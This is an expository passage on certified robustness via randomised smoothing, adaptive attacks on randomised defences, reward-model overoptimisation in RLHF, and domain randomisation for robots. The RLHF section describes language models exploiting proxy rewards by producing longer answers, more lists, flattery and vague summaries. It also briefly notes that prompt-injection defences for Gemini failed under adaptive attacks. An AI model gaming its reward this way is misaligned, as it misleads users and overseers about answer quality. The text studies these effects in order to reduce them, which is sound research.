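The noisy copies form a cloud of points around x. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and f classifies 90% of the cloud as "cat". If an attacker moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.1, the cloud moves with it, but the old and new clouds still share about 92% of their mass. f gives the same answer for a given point whichever cloud it came from. So however irregular f is, at most 8% of the votes can change, and "cat" keeps at least 82%.

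That count is too pessimistic, because no classifier can lose all 8%. The exact minimum comes from the base classifier that would lose the most votes under the shift. It must answer "cat" on 90% of the original cloud, but it can give other answers on the remaining 10%. It loses the most votes when that 10% lies where the shifted cloud is densest relative to the original, which is farthest in the direction of the shift. The worst base classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation.

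Along that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve. A boundary that leaves 90% of the original cloud on the "cat" side lies 1.28σ from x, or 0.64. As the image moves toward it, the guaranteed share of votes falls:

| Length of the perturbation | Smallest possible share for "cat" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

Up to a length of 0.64, "cat" must keep its majority.

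Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the general result, improving on weaker guarantees from two earlier groups. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer in the cloud around x, and pB the probability of the runner-up. After a perturbation of length s, the share of A is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ) and the share of B is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + s/σ). Here Φ gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies below a point, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The two bounds meet when s equals

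R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

R is the certified radius, meaning that no perturbation shorter than R can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the formula gives R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. The radius drops to 0.13 if A wins 60% to 40%, and rises to 1.16 if A wins 99% to 1%.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone. For any perturbation longer than the certified radius, some base classifier with the same vote shares has a smoothed answer that changes.

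### What the vote can repair

The formula closely resembles the one Ford and his co-authors used to estimate the distance from an image to the nearest error. Smoothing turns that estimate into a guarantee, but only for the vote. The base classifier may still fail under a much smaller perturbation.

Smoothing doesn't make a linear classifier more robust. Cohen and colleagues show that it leaves the classifier's answers unchanged and certifies exactly the distance to its boundary. The classifier in the earlier example averages 10,000 weak features. For a typical input the average is 0.03, so the input is a Euclidean distance of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3 from the boundary, and the certified radius is 3 whatever the noise level. The attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 makes a perturbation of length 6, which still flips the answer because smoothing doesn't remove non-robust features.

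Taking a vote over noisy copies of an image can help when the wrong answers occupy small regions close to the image, as they may in an overfitted network like Nakkiran's. Few of the copies land in such a region, and the rest outvote them.

The certificate also doesn't show whether the answer is right. A chest X-ray model that identifies the hospital from a marker in the corner of the image could have a large certified radius, because the marker remains recognisable under noise. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least some chosen size. Even that figure applies only to small perturbations of images like those in the test set, so it doesn't cover images from a new hospital.

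### The cost in computation and accuracy

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for pA, and then set pB to 1 − pA. They choose the limit so that the chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

Suppose 90% of the copies vote "cat" and σ is 0.5, which gives a true radius of 0.64. The certified radius is about 0.63 with 100,000 copies and about 0.55 with 1,000, so certifying a moderate radius doesn't require many copies. A large radius requires many more because it depends on showing that votes for other labels are extremely rare. Even if every copy votes the same way, 1,000 copies can certify a radius of only 1.23, while 100,000 can certify 1.91.

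In tests, certifying one image took 110 seconds for ImageNet and 15 seconds for CIFAR-10. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 noisy copies, it took 0.15 seconds and was right for 65% of ImageNet images. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make the system abstain often by bringing the vote close to a tie, even when the answer with unlimited copies wouldn't change.

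The noise also lowers accuracy. These are some of the results on ImageNet:

| Certified radius | Noise level σ | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

The base classifier was a ResNet-50, which classifies about 76% of ordinary images correctly when trained without noise. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so the model classifies fewer images correctly.

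Smoothing was nevertheless a large advance for certified defences. Most other methods track how a perturbation could spread through each layer of a network, and in 2019 none worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so the proof holds for a network of any size or design.

### Why the base classifier has to know noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but an unsuitable one leads to wrong certified answers or very small certified radii. A noisy copy of a 224 by 224 colour image at σ = 0.5 typically lies at a distance of about 194 from the original, some 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The training data of a network trained only on clean photographs contains no such images.

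Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on images with the same level of Gaussian noise. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), certified accuracy falls sharply without such training. Alternatively, engineers can use an existing classifier and clean each noisy copy with a separate denoising model before classifying it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) describes diffusion models, which many image generators use, as highly effective for this.

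Taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of an input gives noise training a use against attackers that it lacks on its own. The more accurately the noise-trained network classifies those copies, the larger the radius within which no attacker can change the vote.

### Less than half a grey level

A radius of 0.64 limits the total length of the perturbation, on a scale where 1 is the difference between black and white. An attacker could use all of it to change one pixel value by 0.64. Changing every value by the same amount u gives a perturbation of length u√d, where d is the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is 388. The largest uniform change that the certificate covers is therefore 0.64/388 = 0.00165, or 0.42 of a grey level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

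Attacks that spread small changes over the whole image are the ones that exploit many weak features. The main RobustBench test allows changes of 8 levels in every value. Covering changes of that size in a 224 by 224 image would take a radius of 12.2. If pA is still 0.9, σ has to be 9.5 times the difference between black and white, and hardly any picture would remain recognisable. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, a radius of 0.64 covers a uniform change of about 3 levels.

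Cohen and colleagues answer part of this objection by noting that larger images tolerate more noise. Enlarging a 56 by 56 image to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel 16 times lets a classifier average each block of 16 and reduce the noise by a factor of four. It can then handle σ = 2 as well as it handled σ = 0.5 at the original size. The certified radius becomes four times larger, but so does √d, so the uniform change it covers stays at 1.7 levels. Higher resolution therefore doesn't increase protection against uniform changes, and it reduces that protection if the extra pixels hold fine detail that the stronger noise would destroy.

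Changing the type of noise doesn't solve the problem. In 2020 Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that if noise guarantees robustness to changes of a fixed size per value for every base classifier, it must grow in proportion to √d in almost all the values. Greg Yang and colleagues showed that, for large d, methods that use only the vote shares cannot achieve useful certified accuracy when the change per value exceeds a limit that shrinks as 1/√d. Aounon Kumar and colleagues found a similar limit. These results apply to proofs that treat the base classifier as a black box, so a proof that uses more knowledge of the network could do better. An image changed by more than its certified radius may also still get the same prediction.

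### A different noise level for each image

An image whose classification stays the same under heavy noise can have a large certified radius if σ is large, but a less distinct image may be misclassified at the same σ. Choosing σ separately for each image could address this, but it breaks the original proof because an attacker's perturbation might change σ as well as the image. The noise distributions around the original and perturbed images would then have different widths.

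Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate remains valid as long as σ stays constant near the image. They use one smoothed model to choose σ from a short list and another to classify the image at that noise level. Each model has its own certified radius, and the smaller one applies to the whole system. If the choice of σ is stable up to 0.7 and the classification up to 0.9, the system has a certified radius of 0.7. The chances of error in the two estimates add up, so each estimate is allowed half of the permitted total.

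To train the model that chooses σ, they labelled each training image with the noise level that gave it the largest estimated radius. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 0.5, the system certified 15.6% more images in relative terms than earlier methods with variable noise, and at 0.75 it certified 20.0% more. The additional model increased computation at prediction time by about 60%. The limit from high dimension still applies, because each image still gets a certificate of the same form.

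### Faster certificates with weaker guarantees

Lin and colleagues replace most of the repeated passes through the network with a calculation. Their method runs the image through the network once and approximates the network near that image by a linear function, which gives an approximate distribution for the scores that noisy copies would receive. It then samples from a simple distribution over the class probabilities, which takes far less computation than running the network again. They report that the method gives stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation, needs no noise training, and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

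They also argue that their certificate is formally valid, but this claim needs more scrutiny than the speed does. Cohen and colleagues' formula requires a true lower limit for pA. If an approximation of pA is too high, even a careful lower limit on that approximation can be higher than the real pA. A linear approximation works best for small changes, but smoothing noise is usually much larger than the perturbations it protects against.

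*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) accepts a weaker guarantee in return for speed. It uses a quick test to decide whether to trust an answer, and sets the test's threshold using unlabelled images. The threshold limits how often the test accepts an answer that a perturbation has changed. In the ImageNet experiment, the limit was 5% of future inputs on average.

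They compared the methods at a radius of 0.14:

| Method | Images certified | Passes through the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test only | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects the image | 72.4% | 829 |

The quick test takes 51 passes, 50 to choose the label and one for the test itself. Its guarantee holds on average over all inputs, not for any particular image or class. If one class makes up 5% of the inputs, the test could accept a wrong answer for every image in that class and stay within the limit. The radius is also small. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, it changes each pixel by less than a tenth of a grey level.

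Zargarbashi and colleagues also list a 2023 method that doesn't use smoothing. It correctly certifies 35.0% of ImageNet images at this radius, in a single pass and with a guarantee for each image. Ordinary smoothing certifies 56.1%, though with a different network. Smoothing is therefore no longer the only certified defence that works at this scale.

### The error of counting only the copies that remain

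Some systems discard noisy copies before the vote, for instance because the base classifier is not confident about them. Calculating the vote shares from only the remaining copies and putting them into the usual formula can make the certified radius too large. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains and corrects this error.

Suppose a system discards nine out of ten copies, and 90% of the remaining ones vote "cat". Then 9% of all the copies remain and vote "cat", and 1% remain and vote for something else. The proof is about fixed regions of the noise cloud, so it applies to these shares of all the copies. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.09 and pB = 0.01 give a radius of 0.25, whereas using 0.9 and 0.1 would wrongly give 0.64.

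This happens because the proportion of discarded copies changes when the image moves. The original argument limits how quickly each region's share of the whole cloud can change, but not how quickly the ratio of two such shares can change.

Khilji and colleagues give an example with a single input number and σ = 1. The system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1, labels copies below −1 as class 0 and labels copies above 1 as class 1. For an input of −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a certified radius of 0.19. By symmetry, though, the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away, so an input of 0.01 gets the opposite answer despite being within the certified radius. If the discarded copies are counted in the total, the shares are 18.4% for class 0 and 13.6% for class 1, and the formula gives exactly 0.1.

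The correction leaves the system's answers unchanged and needs no extra passes through the network. In a published system that filters copies by confidence, the answers for some images changed within the radius that the mistaken calculation gave. The usual formula remains valid if the filter retains a convex region, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

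### Defences that hide behind randomness

A single-pass defence randomly alters the input, for example by resizing it, shifting it or adding noise, then runs the classifier once. Other versions add randomness inside the network or to the scores it returns. Repeated queries with the same image give varying results, which makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether a small change has helped.

Randomness gives limited protection because an attacker can average it out over repeated queries. Suppose the score for any image varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, and two versions of an image have average scores that differ by 0.02. An attacker who queries each version once will rank them correctly only 56% of the time. The average of n independent answers has a standard deviation of 0.1/√n, so the ranking is right 92% of the time with 100 queries per version and 99.8% of the time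 with 400. Doubling the noise only quadruples the number of queries needed, and makes the system less accurate for ordinary users.

Averaging a randomised model's scores over many runs gives an estimate of the expected score for each image, which is a fixed function. If a small perturbation changes that function a great deal, the model is still fragile, and the randomness has only made the weakness harder to find. Someone with a copy of the model can do the averaging without querying the service. Randomised smoothing already averages over the noise by taking a vote, so an attacker who averages further only learns the answer that the theorem guarantees will not change under small enough perturbations.

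In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model but offered no proof. Their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reports that seven of the nine relied on making gradients misleading or hard to obtain rather than making the classifier robust. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack fell to zero both for a defence that switched off random units inside the network and for one that resized and padded each image at random.

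*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), by Yue Gao, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, found that many random preprocessing defences contained too little randomness to stop even standard attacks that do no averaging. It also found that training a classifier to cope with the random alterations weakens the defence. Engineers usually do this training because the alterations reduce accuracy, but it makes the classifier's answers vary less, so a perturbation that works for one random draw tends to work for others. Smoothing benefits from the same training, because stable answers increase the certified radius.

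Dhar, Xia and colleagues likewise note in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) that attacks that average over the noise have often defeated uncertified random defences.

### How many extra queries the noise costs

Recent measurements suggest that the additional cost can be small. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input of a CIFAR-10 classifier, which lowered its ordinary accuracy by 1%. They then ran existing attacks that see only the classifier's scores and may make up to 1,000 queries per image. These are four of their six tests:

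| Attack and its limit | Success without noise | Success with noise | Mean queries without noise | Mean queries with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, change per value | 99.4% | 80.5% | 112 | 179 |
| Sign, change per value | 99.0% | 66.5% | 230 | 233 |
| Bandit, total length | 82.7% | 11.6% | 546 | 334 |
| BruSLe, number of pixels | 79.8% | 82.9% | 235 | 221 |

Against the Square attack, the noise added an average of only 67 queries, and four out of five attempts still succeeded. The noise worked much better against the Bandit attack but did not help against BruSLe. The average query count includes only successful attempts, so it can fall when noise stops the attacks that would have taken longest, which probably explains the lower average for Bandit.

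None of these attacks was adapted to the noise, so the success rates may overstate how well the defence would work against an attacker who expected it. Javeri and colleagues were also promoting a competing defence, which changes the returned scores by a fixed rule instead of at random. Their results are good evidence that a small amount of noise can leave a classifier easy to attack, but they don't establish how many extra queries an attacker generally needs when noise is added.

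### Testing against an attacker who adapts

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Tests without adaptive attacks can mislead for any defence that lacks a proof, whether or not it uses randomness.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) tested a defence that changes a classifier's scores by a fixed rule without changing its answers. The defence's designers had replaced an earlier version after reviewers' feedback exposed a weakness, and they claimed the new version resisted adaptive attacks. On ImageNet, the defended classifier was 61.7% accurate under a standard attack, but only 41.5% accurate after Fu and colleagues adapted the attack. They propose a replacement that held up better in their own adaptive tests, but those tests can't rule out a better attack.

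A certificate avoids this problem within its radius, because the proof covers every perturbation up to that length, including those from attacks not yet invented. Outside the radius, the smoothed classifier needs the same adaptive testing as any other.

For language models too, a randomised defence that does well on a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across many kinds of defence for Google's Gemini models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. Small changes to an attack were often enough to defeat a defence.

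## Reward models exploited by the language models trained on them

A model can also be exploited without an outside attacker, when engineers use its output to train another model. Engineers want chatbots to give answers that people judge to be good, but people can't judge every answer a language model produces during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. Answers that the reward model overrates get high scores, so training makes them more common.

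### From comparisons to a score

To collect training data, engineers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction:

probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ = 1/(1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

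A response's predicted chance of being chosen over another is 50% if their scores are equal and 73% if its score is 1 higher. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose people tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more information. Length then predicts preference in the training data, and the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even beyond the lengths that people compared. If people slightly favoured answers that flattered them, the reward model could learn to reward flattery in the same way. These patterns are shortcuts, like a hospital's marker on an X-ray, but here training the language model also makes them more common in its answers.

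### Measuring the distance from the starting model

The simplest way to raise the reward model's score is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's parameters in many small steps to make high-scoring answers more probable.

Researchers measure how far either method moves from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

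KL = average of log(new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer)

The average is over answers from the new model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every answer the new model gives is twice as probable as before, the KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

Best-of-n has a simple formula. Let u be an answer's rank on a scale from 0 (worst score) to 1 (best). Selection makes an answer of rank u more probable by a factor of n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u for the best of n answers is −1/n. This gives

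KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-16, the distance is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats. It grows slowly with n, to 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. In a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation had typically reached around 10 nats before true quality started to fall.

### The point where true quality falls

Finding that point normally takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

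The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n, and the gain falls to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Beyond these zero points, the curves predict a model worse than the initial one.

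Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy sooner, since quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion.

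The gold score would never fall in the benign case of Goodhart's law, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data and whose scores are less closely linked to quality. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

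The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people, so errors that it shares with the proxies don't show up in these curves. The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train directly on the comparisons, and the same reinforcement-learning curve fits their results. Correcting for length did not remove the effect and may have made it worse.

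### Distance penalties and early stopping

Engineers usually subtract a penalty for distance, so that training maximises

average score − λ × KL

A larger λ keeps the language model closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like early stopping in their experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty made training settle at a shorter distance. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. They warn that other training settings might change this result.

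Stopping at the peak requires measuring true quality during training, which usually means asking people. A penalty can be applied without those measurements, but the right λ depends on where the peak is. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model, they needed a λ of 0.2 to prevent the fall, and this substantially lowered the final gold score.

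Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point discourages good changes along with bad ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) argue in *Helping or Herding?* that engineers want the model to move wherever they can be confident that its answers improve.

### When a small distance allows a large error

Whether a distance limit guarantees anything depends on the tail of the proxy's error, as the strong version of Goodhart's law does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the level rises. It proves that if the starting model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, the same model can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero.

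The construction makes extreme scores slightly less rare. Suppose the new model scores above a high level t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the original model. Its average score rises by at least 10 in every row of this table, but its distance from the original model depends heavily on how rare such scores were in that model.

| Level t | Answers above t in the new model | KL if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL if it was e^(−t) | KL if scores followed a standard normal curve |
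|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | about 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 | about 50,000 |

With the power-law tail, the distance shrinks towards zero. In the last row, 99.9% of answers come from almost the same distribution as before, and the rest get huge scores. If those scores are almost entirely error, true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, meaning that the optimisation leaves quality no better than at the start.

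If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true value, the best model under the penalty reaches any level of true value as the penalty weakens, provided true value has no upper limit.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad models exist within a small distance, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They had one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 answers from a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a normal curve. They also searched for high-scoring strings of text and found none extreme enough to matter. A model that used the best one 1% of the time would move 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average score. The evidence points to light tails, although no search can cover all possible text.

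In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proved that limiting a different distance measure, the chi-squared divergence, does bound the gap between proxy and true reward, if the two are correlated in the starting model's behaviour. This measure averages the squared relative change in probability. In the power-law example with t = 1,000, the KL is 0.15 but the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000. The drawback is that the new model can't make very rare answers common, even excellent ones.

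### Why the error is not independent

The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although light tails should have prevented this if the error had been independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the error probably depended on quality, because the features that earn a response a higher score than it deserves may also be ones that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

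Kwa and colleagues give an example of how fragile the independence result is. True value follows a normal curve with standard deviation 1, and the error is independent with standard deviation 2. Among answers with a proxy score above 10, the average true value is about 2.1, and it keeps growing as the threshold rises. If the error is removed from every answer whose true value lies outside the range −1 to 1, the proxy becomes more accurate, but the average true value above the same threshold drops to about 0.6. This happens because mediocre answers with large errors are now far more common than answers with a true value above 10. Kwa and colleagues say that the average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. The calculation actually gives a limit of 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, but their conclusion holds because the gain no longer grows without limit.

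Neither version makes quality fall below its starting level. *Constructing Goodhart* attributes such falls to trade-offs. A factory judged on the number of nails it makes can start by improving its machines, which helps. Once the easy improvements are gone, it can raise the count only by making the nails smaller or weaker, and it may shrink its moulds until the nails are useless. In an example from a reader of that post, true value is x + y, the proxy is x, and the options satisfy x² + y² ≤ 2. The best option is x = y = 1, with a value of 2. Maximising the proxy leads to x = 1.41 and y = 0, which cuts the value to 1.41. For a chatbot, x might be how thorough an answer looks and y how quickly it gets to the point.

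### Asking several reward models

If a score may be wrong, an estimate of its uncertainty could help. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds for the last layer and the order of the data. Such a group is called an ensemble. They combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

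combined score = average − w × variance

Here is an invented example with w = 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| One model's error | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.52 |
| An error all five share | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

Averaging ranks the second answer above the first because one hugely mistaken score outweighs four reasonable ones. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty avoids this misranking. But the third answer ranks first under every rule because the models agree on its score.

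In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold score did not fall under either of the two cautious rules with best-of-n up to 12,500. For one size of reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of single reward models by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with mislabelled ones. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a distance penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large.

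The random seeds help only because they show where the data leave the score undetermined. Adding random noise to one reward model's scores would not show this, since the noise would be just as large where the score is reliable. Noise in the labels was harmful, as best-of-n against the average score over-optimised when 25% of the labels were wrong but not when the labels were clean.

### Errors that every member shares

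Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of reward models on comparisons made by real people. For each task and model size, they pretrained five networks from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times. The resulting 25 reward models scored almost equally well on held-out comparisons, but two models from different pretraining runs ranked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

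Ensembles of reward models were more useful when their members had different pretraining. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting model 90% of the time when the ensemble's members differed in pretraining, 87.3% when they differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with single reward models. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some later methods save computation by giving one shared network several output layers. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this sharing also makes the members' errors more alike.

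Even the diverse ensembles shared errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers came to contain lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons did. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source text. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

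Adding more reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent individual part, both with standard deviation 1. One model's error then has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.10, but adding more can't bring it below 1. Disagreement between the models measures only the individual part, so a variance penalty can't correct errors caused by the shared part.

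Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where optimisation moves the language model's answers. They suspect the same weakness in Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at prediction time and treats variation in the output as uncertainty. Like an ensemble, it can miss an error that stays the same under random changes.

### More data, more rounds and other penalties

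Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a distance limit of K nats, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that answers have independent, normally distributed quality. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of m such answers is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average. The distance limit should therefore grow roughly as log(pM), so doubling the data should raise it by only about 0.69 nats.

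Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, three sizes of proxy, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score closely followed a straight line in √log M, which grows by only 40% over that range. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Both fitted far better than √M or M. They have not yet tested the prediction on human preferences or on language models whose parameters change in training.

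New comparisons of the trained model's own answers could be more useful than extra comparisons of old answers. Gao and colleagues' curve implies that splitting a distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score if the constants stay the same. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a simulated gold standard. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the language model from its original parameters each round was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimisation.

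Researchers are also looking for better measures of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common method and lists alternatives, such as reward models that predict a mean and a variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing the single score with a distribution of possible rewards. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the score before best-of-n selection, and aims for an estimate that is higher for answers unlike the training data.

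*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty based on how far an answer's internal features in the reward model are from those of the starting model's answers, with each difference scaled by how much that feature normally varies. A shift of 0.5 counts as five units if the feature's usual standard deviation is 0.1, but as half a unit if it is 1. Unlike a penalty based on disagreement within an ensemble, this penalty could catch an error that every member shares, provided the error makes the answers look unusual. It would also penalise an unusually good answer, as a limit on KL does.

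## Robots, game players and software agents trained in noisy environments

A robot trained in a simulator encounters different physical conditions when it starts work, because no simulator exactly reproduces friction, worn motors and changing light. Engineers have tried to prepare robots for this distribution shift by making the simulator unpredictable.

An agent is a system that acts repeatedly and observes the results. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over one attempt, called an episode.

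### Why a policy tuned to one simulator fails

Engineers use simulators because reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a physical robot can provide. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports a system trained on roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

Suppose a gripper earns 100 points for holding a cube, minus 4 points for every newton of force it applies. In the simulator, the cube slips below 10 newtons. Training therefore finds a policy that squeezes with exactly 10 newtons and scores 60. If the real cube needs 10.5 newtons, the gripper drops it every time and scores −40. A safety margin would have prevented this, but in the simulator any force above 10 newtons only lowers the score.

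Domain randomisation draws the simulator's properties at random for each episode and trains the policy to maximise its average return over all the draws. If the force needed to hold a cube varies evenly between 8 and 12 newtons, each extra newton in that range lets the gripper hold another 25% of cubes. This adds 25 points to the average score and subtracts 4 for the extra force, so the best fixed force is 12 newtons. The gripper then scores 52 on every cube in the range, including the real one. That is 8 points less than the tuned policy scores on the original cube, and the gripper would still drop a cube that needs 13 newtons.

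The same thing happened to the network that Akkaya and colleagues trained to judge the cube's orientation from camera images:

| Training images | Average error in simulation | Average error on the real cube |
|---|---|---|
| Without randomisation | 4.0° | 128.8° |
| With randomised lighting, cameras and materials | 6.5° | 7.8° |

A random guess would be wrong by about 127° on average. The network trained without randomisation was more accurate in simulation than the one trained with it, but was useless outside simulation.

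### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Existing software calculated which turns would solve the cube, so the policy only had to carry them out by flipping the cube or rotating its top face.

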